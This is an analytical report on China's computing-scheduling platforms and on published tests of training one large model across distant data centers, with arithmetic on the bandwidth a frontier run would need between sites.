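A data center joins the network through fiber that carries customers' data and a software interface that lets a platform read the state of the machines and, if the owner allows it, operate them. Purple Mountain Laboratories' *White Paper on Pooled Scheduling for Cross-Domain Training of Large AI Models* (2025) calls for each center to report its chips server by server, because a simple total is misleading. Its sample entry lists 16 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each and ten with eight Huawei Ascend 910B chips each. That makes 208 chips, but a job written only for Nvidia hardware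 can use at most 128 of them.

The platform then needs to describe every center in the same terms. CAICT's identifier for this is modelled on a web address and encodes a resource's type, location and specifications, along with the network path to it. A gateway at each center translates between this common format and the owner's system.

The next step is to match the job to a center. In the Purple Mountain design, the scheduler lists the centers with enough of the right chips, then removes those without enough storage, and then those whose networks are too slow. If no center is left, the job waits. Commercial platforms also match on the customer's preferences, and one in Hubei province lets customers prioritize cost, speed, security, network delay or green electricity. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal (2026) that this matching is a very hard optimization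 problem. The distance between the data and the chips matters, and a job needs different mixes of computing and storage at different stages.

The customer then has to send its data. Huang Daiyong, who leads a computing center project in Guizhou, writes in *Making Computing as Easy to Use as Water and Electricity* (2026) that a company near Hong Kong could send a petabyte (a million gigabytes) to Guizhou in a few minutes over a new cable. An ordinary customer probably could not send it that fast. A petabyte takes almost three hours on a link of 800 gigabits per second, so sending it in five minutes would require exclusive use of more than 30 such links. But three hours is a small delay for a training job that will run for weeks.

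Finally, the platform picks a software package that fits the chips and puts the job in the center's own queue. The center runs the job and the platform bills for it, often by the card-hour (one chip for one hour). Some services now charge per finished task or per token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) instead.

### Storefronts, brokers and schedulers

Few platforms carry out all of these steps across many owners. The telecom operators come closest, since they own both data centers and the fiber between them. China Telecom's platform, Xirang, and a similar one at China Mobile manage the companies' own machines and also take in idle capacity from other owners. Huang calls Xirang a hub that can coordinate computing across the whole country, but his example is a small weather model for Guizhou's own weather bureau, a job that has little need for a national scheduler.

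The Purple Mountain engineers complain that all sorts of products are now called scheduling platforms, and they sort these products into five types.

| Type of platform | What it does | Stage, in the engineers' view |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storefront | A company sells its own capacity, and customers pick the region and chip | Traditional |
| Multi-cloud tool | Opens and manages accounts with several suppliers on a customer's behalf | Transitional |
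| Trading site | Lists suppliers' capacity and prices, and brokers deals | Present |
| Computing scheduling | Buys capacity wholesale and resells it by the task | Emerging |
| Computing-network scheduling | Matches each task to chips and network paths together, across suppliers | Goal |

By this account, the typical Chinese platform in August 2025 was a broker that could tell customers who had chips and at what price, but couldn't schedule any work on them. The white paper acknowledges that the country still has many small, separate pools of computing and no single large one. According to the paper, no one in the world had yet built a system that automatically spreads one model's training over centers with different owners, chips and locations without the user having to handle the details.

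The laboratory builds systems of the fifth type, so it has a reason to rank them above the others. The ranking also predates most of the government's push in 2026. But the comparison to small wells fits the figures for Shenzhen's platform, which CAICT presents as a success. The platform gathers more than 17,000 PFLOPS of intelligent computing from over 130 pools around the country. The average pool has about 130 PFLOPS, far too little for a frontier training run.

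### How much the platforms can see

The government has two national monitoring systems. The NDA oversees a test platform for monitoring and scheduling, based at Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen. The industry ministry has its own China Computing Platform, which grew from ten provinces to all 31 in a year. Its online marketplace has over 200 suppliers and more than 2,000 products, according to the trade newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News (2026). The platform's operators describe unified national scheduling as a next step.

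The Pengcheng platform has published more about its coverage. At the end of March 2026 it monitored 1.37 million PFLOPS of intelligent capacity, about 72 percent of the national total of 1.88 million, CGTN (2026) reported. By late August it monitored 1.45 million, according to Yicai's *More Than 20 Computing Schedulers Join the National Platform* (2026), or about 59 percent of the NDA's national total for July of 2.45 million. The share fell because national capacity grew by some 570,000 PFLOPS from March to July, while monitored capacity grew by only 80,000 from March to late August.

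Global Times reported that the NDA, in its review of 2025, counted 1,129 monitored facilities and 110,000 PFLOPS of schedulable computing. The platform can therefore schedule about 7 percent of the intelligent computing capacity China had at the end of that year, assuming the agency measured both figures in the same way.

Schedulable capacity has probably grown since then. The August announcement added more than 20 scheduling operators to the platform but gave no new total for schedulable capacity. Local governments also have their own targets. Chongqing aims to have 100,000 PFLOPS of schedulable intelligent capacity by 2027, almost as much as the national platform had in the 2025 review.

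The total computing capacity that can be scheduled nationally matches Qingyang's citywide capacity at the end of 2025. Qingyang's machines are in one zone, while the nationally schedulable machines are spread among many facilities. A scheduler may be able to send separate jobs to each facility without necessarily being able to run a single job across all of them.

### Seeing a machine and commanding it

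Deng Qing, who works on the network at Pengcheng, told People's Daily that monitoring serves as the network's eyes. It shows how many chips a center has, where they are and how heavily they are loaded. Officials need this information before they can schedule anything, but an owner can supply it by sending out data continuously, without giving anyone else access to the machines.

To schedule work at a computing center, the platform must be able to open an account there, reserve chips, start and stop a job, and measure what it used. In Sichuan, China Mobile and the provincial platform divided the work of connecting centers into two stages, shallow access and deep access. Under shallow access, a gateway reports the state of the machines, while deep access lets the platform turn capacity on and off for a customer. The project had connected over 540 PFLOPS and served a little more than ten customers,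 including a logistics group, by the time CAICT described it.

Schedulable machines aren't necessarily available, either. If another customer is already renting them, the scheduler has to wait or displace that customer. A center might also offer a platform only its spare capacity and keep its best chips for clients with long contracts.

Yu Yue, a researcher at Pengcheng, told the state television program Xinwen Lianbo in June that a command center for large-scale computing tasks was still in development (*A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs*, 2026). In August the monitoring and scheduling platform as a whole was in trial operation, according to HK01's *China's First All-Domestic 100,000-Chip AI Supercluster Enters Service*.

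### Different owners, chips and places

Chinese engineers describe the obstacles to sharing computing as "different owners, different architectures, different places." The phrase comes from the government's 2023 implementing opinions, which asked the industry to explore ways of connecting computing resources that differ in these ways.

The white paper attributes the mix of chips to the shortage of advanced foreign chips and the many competing domestic designs. Developers who move a model from one maker's chips to another's may have to rewrite a lot of code. According to United Daily News, Shi Tianhui, a co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Qingcheng Jizhi, told Chinese media that open-source software runs on Nvidia hardware within days, while many buyers of domestic machines struggle to use them efficiently. Companies like his make money by solving this problem, but CAICT also lists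 it among the main obstacles.

Fiber between distant centers has become a bottleneck. Xinwen Lianbo reported that the lines between east and west were struggling to keep up with the growth of computing capacity, even as crews laid new cables beside high-speed railways. The Purple Mountain engineers list three complaints companies have about renting public clouds: their data can't leave the premises, the network can't carry it, and they don't trust the machines at the other end.

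Separate ownership of the centers causes engineering problems. Each owner planned its network alone, so two centers may use the same internal addresses for different machines. Each center also has its own job queue, so jobs that need more than one center can block each other. If two jobs each need chips at centers A and B, center A may allocate its chips to the first job while center B allocates its chips to the second. Each job then waits for chips the other holds, and neither can start.

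To fix this, the white paper proposes a shared master queue. A software agent at each center reorders the local queue to match it, so that all parts of a job get their chips at the same time. For urgent jobs, the coordinator first translates each center's priority levels into a common scale, since one center's "administrator" may rank with another's "VIP 3". It then waits until every center involved has found a lower-priority job to evict before telling them all to go ahead. If any center later loses its part of the job, the others must release theirs.

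All this depends on the owners giving an outside coordinator the interfaces and the permission to reorder their queues and throw out their customers' work. A company with paying clients has an obvious reason to refuse. The engineers conclude that ownership is becoming a bigger constraint than the mixture of chips, citing divided authority over scheduling, a lack of trust between institutions and worries about control of data. They also say that other Chinese groups' cross-site training experiments had dealt with distance and mixed chips but never with separate owners.

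Zhang Huawei, a product manager for China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that the industry still has to work out how to schedule resources, how to share the proceeds and whether it needs a single scheduling authority. In September 2026, CAICT still reported many constraints on scheduling across regions, according to United Daily News.

### Why a frontier developer might stay away

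The largest developers may not want a shared scheduler. According to the white paper, they deal in "computing real estate", signing contracts offline for large blocks of chips and keeping them for years. They usually understand the machines better than the owner does, and a platform's standard settings would only slow their models down. If they must use more than one site, they will use no more than three centers, where possible with the same owner, the same kind of chip and in the same city.

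The engineers expect their system to serve ordinary companies that adapt existing models, using perhaps a few dozen chips for three days. Such customers don't care where the chips are as long as the job is quick and cheap. The engineers expect this even though their laboratory describes its ultimate goal as one nationwide supercomputer. Because the scheduling network is growing to meet a different demand from frontier training, its growth is weaker evidence that China can train frontier models across hubs.

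Fang Lei, who heads a cloud company, told China Securities Journal that a model developer could rent some chips from his company and some from a competitor, then connect them over high-speed private lines that the state has helped build. He wants the developer to make the connection because it cares most about the cost. The developer would then have to negotiate with each owner and do the difficult engineering itself. At least for the next few years, this seems a more plausible way to carry out a large training run across sites than relying on a national scheduler to assemble one automatically.

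### Could the state take command?

The documents that govern the network in peacetime are written for willing participants, though in a crisis the government might not ask for permission. The industry ministry's 2025 interconnection plan, which covers public computing resources, calls for work led by the market and promoted by the government. Chongqing wants companies to join its projects by market means. Under a 2026 notice from the Shanghai Data Bureau and the city's telecom regulator, suppliers apply to enter Shanghai's scheduling system and promise to connect their machines, report data and provide a stable service, normally for at least a year.

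Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang sounded more directive when he toured computing sites in May 2026. He called for China to build one national network, pool scattered resources and make its computing system more resilient, according to the Hong Kong financial site etnet (2026). But he also told his hosts to follow market demand, and his remarks on resilience were about protecting facilities, models, data and networks, not about claiming anyone's chips.

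Even so, under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the state can requisition civilian facilities and equipment after it orders mobilization, if its own reserves fall short. It may not need that law for much of the country's capacity, because it already controls the owners. According to CAICT, six companies hold most of China's cloud market, and three of them are the clouds of the state-owned telecom operators. Local governments and state platforms own many other centers. The state could probably clear a cluster for an urgent project just by instructing China Mobile or China Telecom to do it.

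Monitoring would make such orders easier to give. Officials who can see more than half of the country's intelligent computing capacity know roughly whom to call and how busy the machines are, even where they can't operate them. Software that can evict running jobs also exists, at least on a small scale. In a Purple Mountain trial, the scheduler found that the 24 chips needed for a job were occupied, prompted the user to decide whether to evict the other job, and then evicted it.

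Beijing could plausibly clear one large cluster for one developer quickly, because doing so mainly requires authority, which it has. Combining clusters with several owners into one training system is also an engineering problem. The state can order owners to open their queues, but an order can't make different kinds of chip run the same code at the same speed or supply missing fiber links. Engineers would also need time to prepare and test the software. No public exercise has shown whether that would take days or months, so China's ability to set up a dispersed frontier training run quickly remains unproven.

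A government that lost one cluster would therefore more likely restart the whole job at another center than spread it over several. It would need enough free chips of a suitable type and a recent copy of the model saved outside the lost cluster. The white paper describes a way for centers to share saved copies of interrupted jobs, but automatic restart at a different center was still to be built.

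## Field tests of training one model at distant Chinese sites

Spreading one training job over several centers is harder than restarting it at a new one, but Chinese engineers have done it in a handful of published tests. Liu Yunjie cited the best-known result, 98 percent cross-site efficiency over 2,000 kilometers, in the article Ginger River translated. At that rate, a developer with chips in Gansu and on the east coast would lose almost no efficiency by training one model on both. How much can be concluded from the figure depends on the test that produced it.

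### Tracing the 98 percent

Liu had already made the claim in December 2025. Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025) reports that he told Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, that a new research network linked distant computing centers at 98 percent of a single center's efficiency. Liu directs the project, known in English as the Future Network Test Facility or the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI). It has about 55,000 kilometers of optical lines across 40 cities.

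The experiment that officials publicized at the launch was a data transfer and involved no training. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) describes sending 72 terabytes of data from FAST, a giant radio telescope in Guizhou, and Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* gives the distance as 1,000 km. Moving a file is easier for a network than training, because the receiving computer can wait for the whole file, while chips in a training run stand idle whenever the next results arrive late.

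The 98 percent figure most likely comes from an August 2025 white paper from Liu's Purple Mountain Laboratories. The lab's engineers trained one model over fiber links of more than 2,000 kilometers. Their best result was 97.95 percent, which the white paper rounds to about 98.

*China Activates Nationwide AI Network Linking 40 Cities at Near Single-Center Efficiency*, a launch report from the news aggregator Particle.news, gives a time of about 16 seconds per training step for very large models. The fastest step in the white paper took 54.5 seconds, so the 16-second figure must come from a different set-up, with more chips, faster chips or shorter texts. *China unveils largest AI supercomputer* (Aliyeva, 2025) also quotes a remark about models with "hundreds of billions" of parameters, but this may only be a loose translation of the usual Chinese term for models of around 100 billion, the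 size in the white paper. Liu's team may well have run a later, larger test, but no public description of one has surfaced, and only the white paper gives enough detail to check.

### One model on 24 chips

The model was an enlarged version of Mixtral 8x7B, an openly published model from the French company Mistral. The enlarged version had 70 layers and 101 billion parameters, and the engineers trained it on 24 Nvidia H20 chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under American export controls, and its 16-bit speed is about a seventh of the H100's.

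The engineers arranged the chips in six groups of four. The chips in each group were in the same server and used tensor parallelism. Each group ran one stage of a pipeline split between the two sites, so neither site held the complete model. Each training example was 16,384 tokens long, and a normal step processed 30 examples in 15 micro-batches of two.

Only pipeline-parallel traffic crossed the long link. The white paper estimates that data parallelism on a thousand-chip cluster would need hundreds of gigabits per second, whereas tens are enough for pipeline parallelism. The engineers' design therefore keeps data parallelism inside a single center.

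They ran the job at one site, then at two, and changed one setting at a time.

| Sites | Examples per step | Communication overlapped with computation | Seconds per step | Cross-site efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | No | 60.7 | Baseline |
| Two | 30 | No | 68.4 | 88.75% |
| Two | 30 | Yes | 64.4 | 94.26% |
| One | 128 | No | 210.4 | Baseline |
| Two | 128 | No | 214.8 | 97.95% |

Splitting the job initially added 7.7 seconds to each step, but signal travel time accounted for at most about 0.3 seconds of that. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cover 2,000 kilometers of fiber, and each of the 15 pieces crosses the link twice, once forward and once back, which adds up to 0.3 seconds if every crossing delays the whole pipeline. The rest must come from transmitting the data and from chips waiting for it, although long distances also slow some transfer protocols.

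Overlapping communication with computation cut the extra time to 3.7 seconds. With overlap, a group of chips receives the next piece while working on the current one, instead of finishing a piece, sending it on and waiting for the next. The laboratory also copies outgoing data from the AI chip's memory to the server's ordinary memory, and the server's main processor sends it from there so that the transfer doesn't slow the AI chip down.

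The 94.26 percent figure is probably a little high, because it compares a two-site job that used overlap with a one-site job that didn't. Overlap might have sped up the one-site job too, though likely only slightly, since links inside a data center are already fast.

### Why a larger batch raises the figure

The highest result came from a run without overlap on the same network. The engineers put 128 examples in each step instead of 30, which made 64 pieces instead of 15.

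Under ideal conditions, a six-stage pipeline loses 5/20, or 25 percent, of its time to filling and emptying with 15 pieces, and 5/69, or about 7 percent, with 64. In the test, 15 pieces took 60.7 seconds, which implies that each stage needed about three seconds per piece. At that rate, 64 pieces should take 209.4 seconds, close to the 210.4 seconds the engineers measured. The larger batch made even the one-site job faster, raising it from 337 to 415 tokens per second on each chip.

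With 64 pieces, the two-site job lost 4.4 seconds per step. If the long link had delayed every piece by the same amount, the job would have lost about 33 seconds per step and its efficiency would have stayed below 90 percent. Most of the delay therefore seems to occur once per step, as it would if it arose while the pipeline filled and emptied. The step was also three and a half times as long as before, so this delay took up a much smaller share of it. Efficiency would have risen to 96.5 percent even if the loss had remained at the original 7.7 seconds. The white paper doesn't explain why the loss also fell.

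A developer can therefore raise cross-site efficiency without changing the network by giving the chips more work between waits. Efficiency depends on the job as much as on the distance, and the 98 percent figure comes from the most favorable job in the series.

### A busy line and a thin one

The engineers also deliberately sent competing traffic over the long link, which raised the step time from 68.4 to 171.1 seconds and cut training speed by 60 percent. They then turned on deterministic networking, which guarantees capacity and delay for chosen traffic. With the same kind of interference, the step took 70.2 seconds, less than 3 percent longer than on a quiet link.

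The white paper doesn't give the volume of the competing traffic, so the 60 percent figure can't be read as a forecast for a working Chinese backbone. The figure does show that the good results depend on a reserved line. An operator can fairly easily reserve capacity for one experiment, but reserving it for months takes it away from paying customers.

Congestion disrupts training traffic so much partly because AI chips in data centers exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write straight into another's memory. RDMA is very fast but handles lost packets badly, and over 2,000 kilometers a sender can detect a loss only after a full round trip. The laboratory therefore puts a gateway at each end. The near gateway confirms each packet to the sender at once, keeps a copy until the far side has confirmed it, and resends any packet that goes missing.

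A related method had already worked in a network test between Nanjing and Beijing, which are more than 1,000 kilometers apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Development of Data and Computing Convergent Network* that prototype gateways raised throughput there from 25 to 96 gigabits per second. The state operator China Mobile claimed 70 gigabits per second over 5,000 kilometers with its own method, according to China Electronics News (2025). Neither was a training run, but they make it more plausible that a long line can carry the traffic steadily.

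In another trial, the engineers limited one link to 400 megabits per second, less than many Chinese homes have, and training speed fell by 63 percent. A rough calculation shows that the chips spent much of their time waiting for data. Mixtral 8x7B represents each token by 4,096 numbers between layers. If the engineers kept that width at two bytes per number, each piece sent about 270 megabytes across the link, which took 5.4 seconds, while a stage needed only three seconds to do its share of the work.

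Once the scheduler took network speed into account, it avoided the slow link by no longer offering that pair of sites. The job ran on another pair, and its time returned to the original 68.4 seconds. This works in a test bed that has another, faster link available, but it would not help a developer whose chips are connected by the slow one.

### Mixing Nvidia and Chinese chips

In a further run, the engineers added four Tiangai 150 cards, made by the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX, to the 24 H20s. The white paper reports that speed per card was 95.47 percent of that in the original one-site job.

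That comparison makes the mixed job look better than it was. The mixed job used overlap and the baseline did not. It also had four pipeline stages instead of six, which by itself reduces the ideal idle share from 25 to 17 percent. The comparison also counts each two-chip Tiangai card as one chip. When each chip is counted separately, the mixed job's speed was about 84 percent of the baseline.

The system divided one model between two makers' chips at distant sites, and the extra cards contributed to its speed. With 17 percent more cards, the mixed job processed 18 percent more examples per second than the overlapped job on H20s alone, although some of that gain came from the shorter pipeline. But Nvidia made six in seven of the cards. A Chinese developer cut off from American chips would have roughly the opposite mixture, and the white paper does not show how that would perform.

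### Were the chips really in Qingyang and Hangzhou?

The white paper labels one cluster the Qingyang data center and another the Hangzhou data center, but it is unclear whether the machines were in those cities. It describes a test bed in which a central network device connects to two others over separate 2,000-kilometer fibers, with short fiber everywhere else. Two real routes to different places are unlikely to both be such a round length. The engineers could also add traffic to the line and throttle it at will, as they could in a laboratory using long fiber wound on spools or looped back on itself.

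On the other hand, a test with machines in the named cities would have been feasible. Liu and colleagues report that CENI already provided 100-gigabit-per-second channels from Qingyang to ten eastern cities. On balance, the account seems to describe a test bed labeled with city names rather than two working data centers, but it doesn't settle the matter.

Using spooled fiber in a laboratory doesn't change the delay, since light takes just as long to travel 2,000 kilometers on a spool as it does between distant sites. It matters more for reliability, because laboratory fiber carries no other customers' traffic and isn't exposed to damage from construction.

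### GeoPipe and the cost of waiting

In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications addressed the same waiting problem on Chinese chips. They spread 64 Huawei Ascend 910B chips over three data center regions, with links of 120 kilometers and a total capacity of 3.2 terabits per second, and trained versions of the open model Llama-2 with 13 billion and 72 billion parameters. As at Purple Mountain, tensor parallelism stayed inside each server, and only traffic from an eight-stage pipeline crossed between regions.

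In the standard schedule, each stage alternates between forward work on one piece and backward work on an earlier one. If the backward results arrive late from another region, the stage stops, and the delay spreads to the pieces behind it. GeoPipe lets the earlier stage run further ahead before the alternation begins, so that it has something to do in the meantime. The amount of delay this hides is

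hidden delay = ΔN × (T_F + T_B) / 2,

where ΔN is the number of extra pieces the stage starts early, and T_F and T_B are the times it needs for the forward and backward work on one piece. At the Purple Mountain test's pace of about three seconds for both together, each extra piece would hide about a second and a half.

Running ahead uses more memory, because a chip has to keep its intermediate results for every piece it has started until the backward work on that piece is done. Memory soon fills up and limits how far ahead the chip can run. The method also relies on a predictable delay, since the schedule is fixed in advance. This was tested by halving the speed of a switch port from 400 to 200 gigabits per second. With a form of flow control that pauses senders before buffers overflow, throughput stayed stable and no packet had to be sent twice.

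GeoPipe cut the idle share by up to 78.91 percent and shortened the average step by about 9.1 percent. The step time fell by much less because idle time had been only a small part of each step. If both figures come from the same run, the idle share fell from around 11 percent to less than 3 percent.

GeoPipe's 9.1 percent can't be compared with Liu's 98 percent, because GeoPipe compared two schedules across the same three regions, not three regions with one. The one-way delay at 120 kilometers is also only 0.6 milliseconds. GeoPipe is more useful as evidence that Huawei's chips and software can run a pipeline between regions, which matters because China can't count on buying Nvidia's.

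### The operators' larger trials

The state-owned telecom operators have worked over shorter distances with far more chips. In one trial, China Telecom connected 1,024 AI chips over 120 kilometers of existing fiber and trained a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3. According to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*, the company used pipeline and data parallelism and reached more than 95 percent of single-site performance.

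*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes what appears to be the same trial or a closely related one, also using 1,024 chips in two data centers 120 kilometers apart. The team reorganized the exchange of updates to control traffic inside each center, set limits for individual servers and gave the most urgent packets priority. These measures held the loss of long-distance transmission performance to 3 percent, which may not equal the loss of training speed. The researchers work for China Telecom and Huawei, which sell networks and equipment and so have a commercial interest in the results. They submitted the article in June 2025, so the experiment is older than the publication date suggests.

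China Telecom later tested a longer distance. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports a trial with 1,024 chips, a model of 177 billion parameters and 500 kilometers of field fiber, which reached 97 to 99 percent of single-site performance. The two sites, Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing, are only about 70 kilometers apart, so the company looped the optical path to reach 500 kilometers. As in the Purple Mountain test, the delay was real, but the trial didn't show that two data centers 500 kilometers apart had worked together.

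The long link carried 3.2 terabits per second, 1/32 of the 102.4 that the company's machines could together have sent. The result is still plausible. At two bytes per number, the gradient of a model with 177 billion parameters is about 2.8 trillion bits, which such a link moves in under a second. If a step takes 30 seconds or more, two sites that merge full gradients once per step would lose 3 percent or less, even if computation stopped during the transfer.

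China Telecom also built in protection against faults. If a fiber route fails, the optical network switches to another within 50 milliseconds, and the software can resume training from a saved copy. The company says it finds faults in seconds and recovers in minutes. It calls the trial a commercial pilot but names no customer in the announcement.

The test closest to the conditions China would face is also the least documented. In 2025 Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with China Telecom and China Unicom, announced that it had trained a model on mixed chips across 1,500 kilometers. The white paper describes this as a sign of progress but criticizes the industry for making many announcements and disclosing few details. PANews' *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory releases ultra-large-scale cross-domain mixed training technology solution* (2025) reports that the laboratory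 released its method, DeepLink, in July and that the method supports long, stable runs of this kind.

*Di-PS*, a later paper by Li, Chen and colleagues from the same laboratory, presents a system for asynchronous training on clusters with different chips. In asynchronous training, a fast cluster doesn't wait for a slow one at every merge. This suits a mixed pool of chips, but some updates are based on an outdated version of the model.

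According to the white paper, all three state operators have run cross-site tests, over distances from tens of kilometers within a city to more than a thousand between regions. In almost all of the industry's tests, engineers configured and tuned the job by hand.

| Test | Chips | Distance | Model | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple Mountain | 24 Nvidia H20 | Over 2,000 km of fiber | 101 billion parameters | Pipeline | 88.75–97.95% of one-site speed |
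| Purple Mountain, mixed | 24 H20 and 4 Tiangai 150 cards | Over 2,000 km of fiber | 101 billion | Pipeline with overlap | 95.47% per card, against a slower baseline set-up |
| GeoPipe | 64 Huawei Ascend 910B | 120 km | 13 and 72 billion | Pipeline with early starts | Steps about 9.1% shorter than with the standard schedule |
| China Telecom | 1,024, make not named | 120 km | 175 billion | Pipeline and data parallelism | Over 95% of one-site performance |
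| China Telecom | 1,024, make not named | 500 km, looped | 177 billion | Pipeline and data parallelism | 97–99% of one-site performance |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and operators | Mixed makes | 1,500 km | Few details disclosed | Few details disclosed | Announced as a success |

### From tens of chips to tens of thousands

A small test can settle some questions about large runs. Light takes the same time to travel through the fiber whatever the size of the run, so a pipeline that tolerates 2,000 kilometers of fiber with 24 chips shows that distance alone doesn't rule out the method. Pipeline parallelism and fully synchronized data parallelism perform essentially the same calculation at two sites as at one, so a short test doesn't need to prove again that the model learns.

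The efficiency figure is much harder to apply to other systems, partly because it depends on chip speed. Slower chips take longer over each step, so the network delay is a smaller share of the total time and efficiency is higher. If the Purple Mountain engineers had used chips seven times as fast, roughly the speed of an H100, their 210-second step would have shrunk to 30 seconds. The same 4.4 seconds of extra delay would then have cut efficiency from 98 percent to about 87. Better overlap between computation and communication might recover some of the loss, but efficiency would still fall for any developer that obtained faster chips and kept the same link.

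The large batch is harder still to reproduce. A run on 24,000 chips, with 24 in each pipeline, would have 1,000 parallel pipelines, each needing its own share of the link. Giving each pipeline 64 pieces, as in the 98 percent run, would require about 2.1 billion tokens per step. Developers normally use millions or tens of millions, because beyond a certain size a larger batch adds little to what the model learns. They could reduce the batch by putting more chips in each pipeline or making the pieces smaller. But smaller pieces take less time to calculate, while the delay over the link would still be 10 milliseconds, so a delay that had no visible effect in the test would begin to slow training.

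The Purple Mountain engineers tested two pipelines side by side on 32 H20 chips, with a model of 80 billion parameters. Of the jobs in the white paper, this one is structured most like a frontier run. The engineers report that it worked but don't give its speed.

Failures also become more frequent as a job uses more chips. If each chip, together with its share of servers and cables, broke down once in five years, a job on 24 chips would have a failure about every 76 days, and a job on 24,000 chips about every 110 minutes. Each failure stops every chip that works in step with the broken one, at all sites. A test that times only a few steps may not include any failures. China Telecom's recovery takes minutes, which would add up to a noticeable share of the time at 13 failures a day.

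China Telecom's trials are therefore better evidence than the 98 percent figure, even though they covered a shorter distance. They used over 40 times as many chips, sent both kinds of traffic over field fiber and lost only a few percent. A Chinese operator could plausibly train a model on a few thousand chips at two sites several hundred kilometers apart. A run on tens of thousands of chips in several hubs would be another ten to a hundred times larger, and would have to last for months on lines that other customers also want. The largest published Chinese tests used 1,024 chips, and no detailed account describes a test at more than three sites or a model trained from beginning to end.

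## Calculations of what a frontier run would need between sites

China's published tests are much smaller than a frontier run, so what such a run would need from the lines between hubs has to be calculated. The arithmetic is simple, but the results vary enormously with model size, chip speed and how often the chips have to wait for one another.

In the worst case, the chips stand idle whenever data is on its way between sites. A training step then takes

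T = T_calc + n × D/v + V/B

Here T_calc is the time for the calculation itself, D is the length of the fiber, and v is the speed of light in it, about 200 kilometers per millisecond. n is the number of times per step that the chips wait for a signal to cross. V is the amount of data that has to cross in each direction, and B is the bandwidth, the amount of data the line carries per second.

Over 2,000 kilometers, the one-way delay D/v is 10 milliseconds. Hollow fiber would reduce it to just under 7, and nothing would reduce it much further, so a job with a very large n is unsuited to long distances whatever the developer spends. A job with a large V needs enough capacity on the line, which the developer can buy.

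### Sending intermediate results down a pipeline

In the Purple Mountain test, each piece of a batch sent about 270 megabytes across the line if the enlarged model kept Mixtral's width of 4,096 two-byte numbers per token. It almost certainly did. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) lists the original Mixtral 8x7B with that width and 46.7 billion parameters. Expanding the original from 32 layers to 70 at the same width would give about 102 billion parameters, and the Purple Mountain engineers reported 101 billion. The 270-megabyte estimate is also consistent with their run on a line of 400 megabits per second, where a step took 185.3 seconds. Pieces much larger than 600 megabytes could not have crossed in that time, and pieces smaller than about 200 megabytes would not have caused so much waiting.

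Fifteen pieces crossed in each direction during a 64-second step, an average of 0.5 gigabits per second each way for a pipeline of 24 chips. A hundred thousand of the same H20 chips would form about 4,170 such pipelines and send about 2 terabits per second each way. The same number of H100s, which are nearly seven times as fast, would send about 14 terabits per second. These figures assume that the model stays the same, each pipeline crosses between the sites once, the H100s reach the same share of their theoretical speed, and the traffic flows evenly.

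Scaling up the test literally would again make the batch far too large, but this does not affect the traffic estimate, because each token adds eight kilobytes of traffic in each direction regardless of batch size. Traffic depends on how many tokens the whole system processes per second, so a developer who replaces each fast chip with seven slow ones needs the same line as before.

The choice of model matters a good deal. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter that the model uses, so

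traffic (bits per second) = 16 × width × useful operations per second / (6 × parameters used per token).

Training Llama 3 405B on 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed would require about 4 terabits per second between sites. Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta, is 16,384 numbers wide and uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, would require about 21 terabits per second on the same chips. It is only 7,168 numbers wide, but it uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the chips would process tokens eleven times as fast. Sparse models of this kind need less computing per token but more bandwidth between sites.

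### Merging the whole update

With data parallelism, the sites exchange whole updates instead. For two sites, Chen and colleagues estimate that merging the updates takes two crossings of the line plus the time to send two bytes per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, each way. Sending it takes 40 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, 20 seconds at 800 gigabits, and 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits. The two crossings add only 0.02 seconds over 2,000 kilometers.

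How much a 40-second merge slows training depends on how long each step takes. Suppose that the model uses all trillion parameters for every token, and that 100,000 H20s train it at 40 percent of their theoretical speed. They would process about 30 million tokens in 30 seconds, a plausible batch for a model of that size. If the chips wait for each merge, cross-site efficiency would be 43 percent at 400 gigabits per second and 95 percent at 10 terabits. H100s would finish the same batch in about four and a half seconds, so their efficiency at 10 terabits would be only about 74 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require nearly 70 terabits per second.

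Engineers can send parts of the update early, but most of the sending still has to happen near the end of the step, because a layer's gradient is not final until the last piece of the batch has passed back through that layer.

A pipeline that splits a model's layers between sites sends a set of numbers equal in size to the model's width for every token, while data parallelism sends one number per parameter for every batch. The pipeline therefore sends less data when the batch has fewer tokens than the model's parameter count divided by its width. That threshold is about 25 million tokens for Llama 3 405B and 96 million for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens, so a pipeline between two sites would have needed about a third less traffic than data parallelism.

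In the Purple Mountain test the threshold was also about 25 million tokens, but the ordinary batch held only half a million, so the pipeline sent about a fiftieth of what data parallelism would have sent. That advantage mostly disappears at frontier batch sizes. A pipeline still spreads its traffic over the whole step instead of sending it in a burst, as data parallelism does.

Adding sites to a data-parallel run requires little extra bandwidth per link if the sites form a ring, because each link carries roughly one copy of the update each way per merge, however many sites there are. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) uses this arrangement for an imagined American run on 10 gigawatts of power, spread over 23 sites and 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the chips take about five seconds to process each batch of 1.1 billion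 tokens.

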